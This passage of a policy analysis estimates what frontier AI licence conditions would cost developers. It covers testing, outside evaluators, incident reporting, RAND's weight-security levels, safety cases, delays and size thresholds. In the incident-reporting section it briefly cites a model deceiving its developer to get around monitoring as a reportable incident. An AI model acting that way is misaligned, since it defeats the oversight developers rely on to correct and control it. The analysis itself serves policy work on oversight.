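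These estimates deserve little weight. The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, written by the chatbot Claude, allots 400 to 600 hours in the first year to the safety protocol, 300 to 400 to the outside audit and 100 to 150 to incident reporting. It gives a total of 1,200 to 1,600 hours for each later year, but its items for those years add up to only 800 to 1,115. The mistaken 1,600 is also the top of Rinehart's range.

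New York has since amended the law, replacing the safety protocol whose cost the chatbots estimated with a "frontier AI framework" (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator and pay a share of the scheme's running costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

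Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. An analysis for the California Legislature estimates the state's own costs, such as those of enforcing whistleblower protections. SB 53 should cost developers less than the original New York bill because it doesn't require a yearly outside audit.

Estimates in hours tend to leave out the time a company spends answering a regulator's questions. Wu and Liu run PerceptIn, a start-up that makes small self-driving vehicles. A European city asked PerceptIn for a plan covering 40 risky situations before a trial. The company budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but each answer led to more questions, and the process took 400 days of staff time and $200,000. Wu and Liu put the cost of compliance across the company's projects at $344,000 per deployment, more than twice the $150,000 it spent on research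 and development. These are one company's own figures, and vehicles on public streets raise different problems from AI models. But the overrun happened because the city had no standard procedure, and an AI regulator would probably have none in its first years either.

Anthropic's June framework would require more writing than the New York bill, including two risk reports a year. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries of €200,000 for legal and operations staff and about €425,000 for a specialist researcher. With overheads, a reasonable average is $400,000 per person a year. Five people working full time on the framework, the risk reports and the system cards would cost $2 million a year. Most of that is fixed, and only the cost of the system cards rises with the number of models.

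### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The Future Society's cost estimate for internal tests covers five people, including two specialists in attacking AI models, for three months. That is a small team for the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, because a biologist who can judge whether a model helps with a pathogen usually can't judge whether the model can break into a computer network. Employing three people for each danger would cost $4.8 million a year.

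The tests also use computing power. If a developer runs each of 1,000 test tasks ten times, and the model uses a million tokens per attempt, the tests cost $100,000 at $10 per million tokens. This cost rises with scale, and also with capability, because a model that can work on one task for a whole day needs tests that last as long.

Some tests require human volunteers. To find out whether a model helps beginners plan laboratory work, researchers can give one group access to the model and another only the internet, then compare the results. With 100 participants for ten days at $300 a day, such a trial costs $300,000, excluding analysis. Computing brings the total to $400,000 for each new model. Designing the tests is a fixed cost, and a developer can reuse them until its models begin to pass them all.

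### Outside evaluators, visiting and resident

The Future Society estimated that a one-month external evaluation would cost about €92,000. This covers ten expert-days at $3,000 each, a flat €30,000 fee for the evaluator's support, and the time of one and a half of the developer's own staff. The Future Society then added 10% for the chance that a 10^24 FLOP model fails and needs a second review. For a 10^26 FLOP model, it assumed a three-month review and a 90% chance of failure, which brings the expected cost to €410,000.

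The flat fee comes from industries such as medical devices and construction products, where inspectors have standard procedures that AI evaluators mostly lack. Ten expert-days a month is also little time to examine a developer's models and publish a judgement on four kinds of catastrophe. If there were two reviews a year and each took 120 expert-days, the fees would be $720,000, and hiring one employee to answer the evaluators' questions would bring the total to about $1.1 million. The fees alone would be more than three times the median rise in audit fees that GAO found when listed companies lost their exemption.

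Fees could also rise if evaluators had to meet security requirements. Anthropic wants anyone with privileged access to a model, such as a version without its safeguards, to protect that access in proportion to the danger. An evaluator would have to pay for secure premises and systems and pass the cost on to its clients. The cost of outside evaluation rises with the number of reviews, but only slowly with the size of the developer.

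Embedded evaluators have no published price. At $3,000 a day for 220 days a year, each would cost $660,000. Two evaluators, with one employee to assist them, would cost about $1.7 million. A government inspector would cost much less, and the developer would pay nothing directly if the state covered the salary. A larger laboratory would need more evaluators because it has more projects to watch, but even a start-up with one model would need at least one.

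### Reporting incidents

Filling in an incident report takes little time. The Claude breakdown budgets 50 to 80 hours a year after the first year. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and California gives them 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Noticing the incident is harder. Anthropic's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. To catch that, the developer has to monitor how its own staff and systems use the model. Under the framework, the 15 days start at discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring would discover and report fewer incidents. If a licence also required round-the-clock monitoring, staffing one post would take about five people, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness, and would cost about $2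 million a year. That cost is almost entirely fixed, because someone has to be on duty however many models the developer has.

### Protecting weights from criminals and from states

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels for model weights, each corresponding to a stronger attacker than the last. The report distinguishes 38 kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

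| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A careful software company would want SL2 anyway to protect its business, so a licence that asked for no more would add little. SL3 takes more work. The developer has to keep the weights in a few controlled places, limit who can copy them, watch for misuse by its own staff and hire people to attack its defences. A laboratory starting from nothing might need 25 security staff:

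- ten to keep two monitoring posts open at all hours;
- eight engineers to build and maintain the access controls;
- three people to vet staff and look into suspicious behaviour;
- four people to test the defences.

The staff would cost $10 million a year, and equipment, software and outside testers might add $5 million. The staffing is a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms only that closing the industry's security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings.

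The cost of an SL3 condition would fall mainly on newcomers. The leading companies are already at about that level, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary. In *Security*, an earlier talk, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed that most of them were only finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. If either is right, incumbents would pay little or nothing more, while a newcomer would face most of the $15 million before it had any revenue. Little of that cost depends on scale, since a company with ten times as many chips in one building doesn't need ten times as many people watching the network.

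The cost is much higher when the attacker is a powerful state. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an operation with the strength of 1,000 experts, possibly working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would keep all development on a network with no outside connection and hold the weights there in enclaves that run only tested and approved software.

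A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave is a last defence. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief would need 185 days to copy it out through a connection limited to one megabit per second. The same limit might also prevent the developer from training one model across several sites.

The buildings would follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would normally have no windows, and would need interlocking doors, shielding against radio signals, and at least two specially vetted people present at all times. That staffing rule alone would require about ten employees per site and cost $4 million a year, however many chips the site holds.

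IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding", and proposes that the government own them and run them jointly with companies. The estimate doesn't separate out the extra cost of SL5, and a large AI data centre already costs tens of billions of dollars with ordinary security. Suppose a developer builds a $5 billion site and SL5 adds 10% to the price. Spread over five years, the extra $500 million comes to $100 million a year. A security staff of 100 would bring the total to $140 million a year, not counting the time researchers lose by working on a closed network.

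No developer can buy SL5 today. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, suggests that reaching it could take five years of research and development. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to guard against state agencies without the government's help. If a licence required SL5 now, even the richest applicant would fail. Incumbents would then gain if the law exempted the models they already sell.

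### Would a secured cloud count?

Smaller developers usually rent their chips, and a cloud company can spread the cost of guards, shielding and network monitoring over many customers. Developers might be able to rely on that security to meet a licence condition, depending on what the condition covered. If it covered only the place where the weights are stored, a certificate from the cloud company might be enough. Anthropic's framework is broader and covers the whole development environment, including the developer's own internal processes and the access it gives to partners. A cloud company can't stop a developer's employee from using a stolen password or selling the training code.

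Renting would therefore probably cover part of an SL3 condition. The tenant would still need to control its accounts, vet its staff and monitor how they use the weights, and the cost of doing so is mostly fixed.

A developer that rents computing at SL5 and doesn't want to trust the cloud company needs chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips fall short of this. The protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor in the host computer, and manufacturers don't promise that their designs will withstand someone who can physically tamper with them. The developer's researchers would also have to work from a secure room, because the draft applies the same building rules to every place from which people can reach the network. Cloud companies already run closed data centres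 for the American military's secret information, so a rented SL5 site may become possible, but it would be very different from an ordinary cloud account.

### Safety cases

A licence could require a *safety case* as well as test results. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a facility. The developer has to justify its whole approach, not just show that it followed a list of steps.

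*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a model of 10^26 FLOP. The case is meant to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test can measure so small a chance directly, so the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event. The evidence is a survey of possible risks, expert opinion on which abilities matter, the developer's own tests, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release. If later training or better techniques went beyond the safety margin in that forecast, the developer would have to write a new case.

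Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to add two kinds of cost. One is documentation, which involves keeping records and turning them into an argument. The other is improving risk management, which adds costs only for developers whose practices are not yet good enough, and these are more likely to be newcomers. Safety cases also bring more legal uncertainty than specific rules, because the regulator has to judge the argument as a whole.

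Buhl and colleagues list developers' ability to absorb these costs among the conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules. They think frontier AI is likely to meet this condition, because frontier training is so expensive that only companies with ample resources would fall under the requirement. This is reasonable for the largest laboratories, but less convincing for a well-funded challenger that has committed most of its money to chips and has few people to spare. The cost is also hard to limit in advance, because nobody yet knows how to make a reliable safety case for a model that has dangerous abilities. A developer could spend $6 million a year on fifteen additional staff and still not produce an argument that a regulator accepts.

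### Annual totals for one developer

Three sets of conditions show the range of costs. Each estimate assumes $400,000 per employee and $3,000 per day for each outside expert, and covers a typical year after the developer has set up its systems.

- **Low.** The developer releases one covered model a year, and the regulator accepts SL2 security, which it already has. Documents, tests and evaluation cost what The Future Society estimated for a model of 10^24 FLOP. Outside testers spend 30 days attacking its defences.
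- **Middle.** The developer releases two models a year under duties like those in Anthropic's framework. It builds SL3 security from nothing, runs one monitoring post around the clock, and pays for two embedded evaluators.
- **High.** The developer releases four models a year, has 20 people writing safety cases and reports, and protects a $5 billion site to SL5. It employs 30 testers and spends $2 million per model on experts and computing. Outside evaluators carry out six reviews of 300 expert-days each, with four employees to help them. The developer also has two monitoring posts, and pays for five embedded evaluators and two assistants.

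| Duty | What the cost rises with | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, risk reports, system cards | Mostly fixed; system cards rise with models | $0.4 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Design is fixed; running them rises with models and scale | $0.4 million | $5.6 million | $20 million |
| Independent evaluation | Number of reviews | $0.1 million | $1.1 million | $7 million |
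| Incident reporting | Mostly fixed | Under $0.1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Embedded evaluators | Scale, with a minimum of one | None | $1.7 million | $4.1 million |
| Security | Mostly fixed for each site at SL3; scale at SL5 | $0.1 million | $15 million | $140 million |
| **Total** | | **$1 million** | **$27 million** | **$183 million** |
| Largest item | | Documents and tests, about equally | Security (55%) | Security (76%) |

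The middle total hardly depends on how many models the developer releases. Releasing one instead of two would save $400,000 on experts and computing and a little time on system cards, together less than 2% of the total. The developer's existing security and staff matter much more. With SL3 security already in place, the total falls from $27 million to about $12 million, and a laboratory that also employs the testers and monitoring staff would pay less still. The high total is the least certain because it assumes that SL5 adds 10% to the price of a data centre, which is a guess. If SL5 added 20%, the high total would be $283 million.

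## How do those costs compare with a training budget?

The middle set of conditions would cost $27 million a year, about 0.1% of what Anthropic now spends on research computing. The same amount is nearly a fifth of what MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent in the year to September 2025. Both shares would be much larger if measured against final training runs alone, which are usually a small part of research spending.

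### What developers spend

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Poleg plots estimates up to July 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. They include electricity and a share of the price of the chips, which the developer can reuse. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that using cloud rental prices instead gives a figure about twice as high on average.

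A leading laboratory spends much more than this each year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), citing the company's stock market prospectus, reports that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. In the third quarter alone the total reached nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If research still took at least half, Anthropic was spending roughly $20 billion a year or more on research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025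 budget.

Smaller developers rarely publish such figures, but MiniMax and another Chinese company, Z.ai, had to disclose them when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two companies' spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The table also includes Denain and Wu's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

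| Company | Period | Research computing | Final runs of released models | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, for example, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Z.ai's total also leaves out the computers it owns. But final runs would still be a minority of research spending even if the estimates were off by half.

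### What the final run leaves out

Before its final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that regulators should count all of this, because otherwise a developer could move spending into exempt categories. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches.

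DeepSeek-V3's reported cost, for example, left out the training of R1, a stronger reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. Omissions like this matter more than they used to. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, on large amounts of general data, used 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Epoch AI points out that developers now rely much more on synthetic data, learning from other models and later training for reasoning.

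Casper and colleagues would exempt any open model or dataset that a developer obtains free from someone else, so a start-up that adapts an open model would count only its own work. They would also exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society. This second exemption also makes sense when comparing compliance costs with training budgets. If safety tests counted as part of the training budget, a developer that had to run more of them would seem to carry a lighter burden.

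Which budget to use depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to become a frontier developer should compare the cost of a licence with the cost of all the research it would have to pay for. A university that wants to train a single large model, and would not otherwise need a licence, should compare the licence cost with the cost of that model.

### The price of 10^25 FLOP

The computing cost of a run follows from its size in four steps, here for Nvidia's H100 chip:

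1. The chip's peak is about 10^15 operations a second. Training typically gets much less, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, the chip does 4 × 10^14 a second.
2. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour.
3. Dividing 10^25 by that gives about 7 million chip-hours.
4. At $2 an hour, the run costs $14 million.

Training cost is proportional to the number of operations, so a 10^26 FLOP run costs $140 million and a 10^27 FLOP run costs $1.4 billion. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was probably Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

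The cost of training depends heavily on utilisation and rent. For the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, Denain and Wu assume that training reaches 15 to 35% of the chip's peak and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those rates, 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its successes, uses chips less efficiently because generating the attempts takes so much time. At 10% of the peak, the H100 run would cost $56 million instead of $14 million.

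The next table repeats the calculation for four generations of Nvidia chips, each running at 40% of its peak. The rents are round-number assumptions, set higher for the B200 because it is much faster.

| Chip | Announced | Peak operations a second | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Assumed rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 56 million | $2 | $111 million |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 22 million | $2 | $45 million |
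| H100 | 2022 | 10^15 | 7 million | $2 | $14 million |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 3.1 million | $4 | $12 million |

On these assumptions, the cost fell by an average of 27% a year, but the last step saved little. Training on B200s is cheaper than training on H100s rented at $2 an hour only if a B200 rents for less than $4.50 an hour, and rents can rise when chips are scarce. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers can roughly double the speed of either chip, which would reduce the B200 cost to about $6 million.

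Compliance costs won't fall in the same way, because most of the middle total is salaries. That total is already more than twice the $12 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP run on B200s. If the run kept getting 27% cheaper each year, it would cost about $2.5 million after five years, and the middle total would be eleven times that. A licence threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover developers with smaller and smaller budgets.

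The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a 10^25 FLOP model came to 0.42% of investment, but the same dollar amount would be about 8% of the cost of a $14 million training run.

### Compliance as a share of research computing

The table below divides the low, middle and high compliance totals by a year's spending on research computing. The $1 billion figure for a well-funded challenger assumes that a company like Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion, spends all of it on computing over two years. The $2 million figure for a start-up that adapts open models is only an illustration.

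| Developer | Research computing a year | Low: $1 million | Middle: $27 million | High: $183 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory (Anthropic, late 2026) | $20 billion | 0.005% | 0.14% | 0.9% |
| Well-funded challenger | $1 billion | 0.1% | 2.7% | 18% |
| Mid-sized laboratory (Z.ai) | $216 million | 0.5% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Mid-sized laboratory (MiniMax) | $141 million | 0.7% | 19% | 130% |
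| Start-up that adapts open models | $2 million | 50% | 1,350% | 9,150% |

Nobody proposes a licence for start-ups like those in the last row, because even the low total would take half of their computing budget.

The high total overstates the cost for the challenger and the mid-sized laboratories because it includes protecting a $5 billion site that none of them would need. With a $1 billion site, the challenger's total would be about $103 million, or 10% of its spending on research computing. MiniMax rents all its research computing, so it could not meet SL5 until a cloud company offered computing at that level.

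Including salaries would make the budgets larger and the percentages smaller. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing the models that Epoch AI examined in its 2024 work. If the same were true of MiniMax, the middle total would take 10 to 14% of its whole research budget, compared with 19% of its computing budget. The percentage would also be lower if MiniMax already had SL3 protection, in which case the middle conditions would take 8.5% of its research computing budget.

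Counting only final training runs raises the percentages. The middle total would equal about 85% of what MiniMax spent on the final runs of its released models, and slightly more than Z.ai spent on all of its final runs. For a frontier laboratory with a single $500 million run, it would equal 5.4% of the cost of that run.

Dividing each total by a percentage gives the research computing budget at which compliance reaches that share:

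| Conditions | 1% of the budget | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $100 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Middle | $2.7 billion | $540 million | $108 million |
| High | $18.3 billion | $3.7 billion | $732 million |

A developer with less than about $100 million a year could hardly afford the middle conditions, while one with several billion would barely notice them. Well-funded challengers fall in between. An extra 2.7% probably wouldn't stop investors from backing a company they thought could catch up with Anthropic. In the Cournot model, a market that supports nine firms would support 8.9 if fixed costs rose by 2.7%, and 8.2 if they rose by MiniMax's 19%. Neither increase is close to the doubling that the drug amendments of the 1960s seem to have caused.

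Today's leading developers were recently small enough for such a cost to matter. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing for all purposes in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and $7.33 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). The middle total would have taken 6% of its computing budget in 2023 and 0.4% in 2025. At its late-2026 rate of spending, it would take 0.07%. Anthropic could probably have paid for a licence in 2023, but it would have had noticeably less money for chips.

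A large laboratory already does much more safety work than these totals would pay for. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research computing cost $20 billion a year, the safety share would be $1.2 billion, more than 40 times the middle total. Much of this work is research that no licence would require, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic already meets the licence conditions. But it suggests that the direct cost of the middle conditions would not be a serious reason for a leading laboratory to oppose them.

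### What a delay costs

None of these totals includes the cost of waiting for the regulator. A start-up with $60 million in cash that spends $5 million a month can last a year without income. During a three-month review it would spend $15 million, a quarter of its cash. That is more than half the middle total and fifteen times the low one. Under a light licence, waiting for a slow regulator could easily cost a small developer more than meeting all the licence's requirements.

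The model also ages during the review. Suppose it would earn $4 million a month at launch, and that better models from rivals would reduce this steadily to nothing after 12 months. It would earn $24 million in all. If the review takes up the first three months, the start-up loses $10.5 million, or 44% of the total, because it misses the best months. More generally, a delay of d months in a useful life of T months loses a share of

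1 − (1 − d/T)²

of the earnings. A one-month delay would lose 16%. If earnings stayed level until the model became obsolete, the three-month delay would lose only 25%.

Adding the $15 million to the $10.5 million gives $25.5 million, but the cost is that high only if the staff and chips do nothing useful during the review. If the team works on its next model while it waits, it still gets something for its $5 million a month, and the loss is closer to $10.5 million. The company spends the cash either way, which may matter most to one that has to raise money again within the year.

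A delay costs large laboratories more in dollars than it costs small ones. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If a new model would add 10% to that, a three-month delay would cost about $1.2 billion, several times the high compliance total. Unlike most compliance costs, lost revenue grows with the size of the business. But a large laboratory has other models to sell in the meantime. Anthropic would keep about nine tenths of the revenue it could have had, while a start-up whose only product was delayed would have none.

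A licence to train would impose the delay earlier, before the developer has a model to sell. Finishing the 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s. If the developer has already rented them and permission comes a month late, the idle chips cost $4.7 million, a third of the price of the run. The developer could wait for permission before renting the chips, but then it might have to queue for them as well.

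The start-up recovers some of this loss because a run that starts later can use cheaper chips and better methods. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a training run can sensibly last. If the cost of computing falls by 27% a year, a three-month wait makes a $14 million run about $1 million cheaper, but the start-up spends $15 million in those months.

### Waits that slow only the leaders

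A waiting period can also help smaller developers if it applies only to the companies ahead of them. Amodei's proposed speed limit might do this. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it would keep a much stronger new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Amodei says could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The wait covers only models that advance the frontier, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A company six months behind would have no such models, so it would not have to wait.

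The leader's researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the leader would lose only part of that time. If the new model would make research 20% faster, then in a 90-day wait they would do what would have taken 75 days with the new model, a loss of 15 days. With three such models a year, the leader would lose about six weeks a year. With a 14-day wait, it would lose a little over two days per model. If the new model would double the speed of research, the leader would lose 45 days in a 90-day wait.

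The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At 15 days per model, 90-day waits would take about a dozen generations to close a gap of that size, if nothing else changed. The waits would matter much more if AI took over most of the research, since each new model might then speed up the work several times over. Fourteen days is too short to help followers much, and Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, thinks it is also far too short to make AI safer.

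The wording of a law could remove even this benefit. If "much stronger" meant stronger than the developer's own previous model, a small company that made a large jump while catching up would also have to wait, even if its new model were no better than its rivals' existing ones. If it meant stronger than any model in use, only the leading developers would have to wait.

Followers also depend on leaders for ideas and sometimes for training data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A developer that learns this way needs fewer experiments of its own. That may be why final runs made up a larger share of MiniMax's research spending, although Z.ai's figures don't fit that explanation. The more followers copy, the more slowing the leaders also slows them, so the gap closes by less than the length of the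 wait.

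## Can size thresholds and tiered duties spare smaller developers?

If the middle set of conditions costs about $27 million a year whatever a developer's size, legislators can exempt developers that couldn't afford it or use *tiered obligations*, which become heavier as a developer or model passes set thresholds. American states and the European Union already have rules of this kind. How well they work depends on what the threshold measures and whether the developers it spares are less dangerous.

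### Who the rules cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have much the same structure. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists their shared elements as safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, enforcement and whistleblower protection. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, defines frontier models and large developers largely as the state laws do. The draft's main duties would apply to developers that train models with more than roughly 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*.

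The table compares the three state laws with the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's June framework.

| Rule | Compute line | Company test | Smaller developer above the compute line | Larger developer above the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue | Short report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The same, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
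| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue | Close to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | The same, plus a safety framework, a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Close to California's | Close to California's | Fewer duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with simpler ways to comply for small firms | The same duties without the relief |
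| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | None | All the duties listed earlier |

Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, but its framework has no lower tier, so a developer that doesn't meet the company test has no duties under it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as the companies the framework would cover.

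In Europe, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP owes the same basic duties as Google. Small firms get some relief, which is easy to qualify for. European law generally treats a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either its turnover is at most €50 million or its balance sheet is at most €43 million. An independent laboratory with 60 staff, no sales and $2 billion in the bank would count. It would still have to test and protect its models, so the relief saves more on documents than on the expensive duties. The European Commission can also exempt a model above the threshold if the developer persuades it that the model poses no systemic risk, and it can designate a smaller model that does.

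### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks had already accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026), when he criticised the threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He wrote on X on 17 October 2026 that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed cutoff, and on 30 November he argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

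His arithmetic is right, but the objection holds only if the compute threshold is the sole test. The June framework doesn't rely on compute alone, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would stay exempt however cheap computing became.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But the draft seems to have changed who is covered. It kept a $500 million revenue test (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*) and arranged its duties in two tiers. Anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP counted as a "frontier developer" regardless of revenue. Sacks was therefore right that the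 bill's definition would reach more start-ups over time. Their costs would depend on the lower tier. If it resembled California's, the cost would be closer to the low total of $1 million a year than to $27 million.

Most start-ups adapt other companies' models and never train a large one, but the draft's counting rule could still cover some of them, so "most of Silicon Valley" is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning", reinforcement learning or other material change. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a start-up spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it, the resulting model is over the threshold, and a court might decide that the start-up had trained it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as its developer only if the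 modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than an ordinary start-up would use. The same rule in an American bill would answer much of Sacks's objection.

Amodei has pointed to the $500 million company-size thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a way to spare firms unlikely to build frontier models, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions really free them from higher compliance burdens. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though WIRED thought a handful could.

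### What should the threshold measure?

Training compute is easy to calculate in advance, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. Such models perform better when they use more compute to answer each question, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't count that. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that more efficient designs let laboratories train sophisticated models with less compute than before.

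Compute is also hard to count, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed runs and the compute used by models that generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states could adopt the same compute threshold but count compute differently, so that one covered a model and the other exempted it.

Training cost is even harder to determine. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) describe a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on about a million worked solutions from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They estimate that the final run cost under $1,000, while the two companies' research behind it cost closer to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would cover the model only if that research counted toward its training cost.

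Appenzeller and Perault, who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would base thresholds on revenue instead. A company with high revenue can pay lawyers and auditors, and its revenue shows that people use its product. Revenue is also easy to check, since companies already report it for tax.

Their firm has money at stake because it invests in start-ups that spend heavily on training long before they sell much, including Thinking Machines Lab, whose funding round it led. A revenue test would exempt such companies in the years when they train their first large models. The argument is still good with regard to ability to pay, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had nothing on sale.

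The level of a threshold matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault think Colorado's proposed threshold of $5 million was too low and suggest that something like the $100 billion in a Texas proposal would separate start-ups from large companies. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came to about $46 billion at an annual rate, so the Texas threshold would have exempted it, even though it develops some of the world's most capable models.

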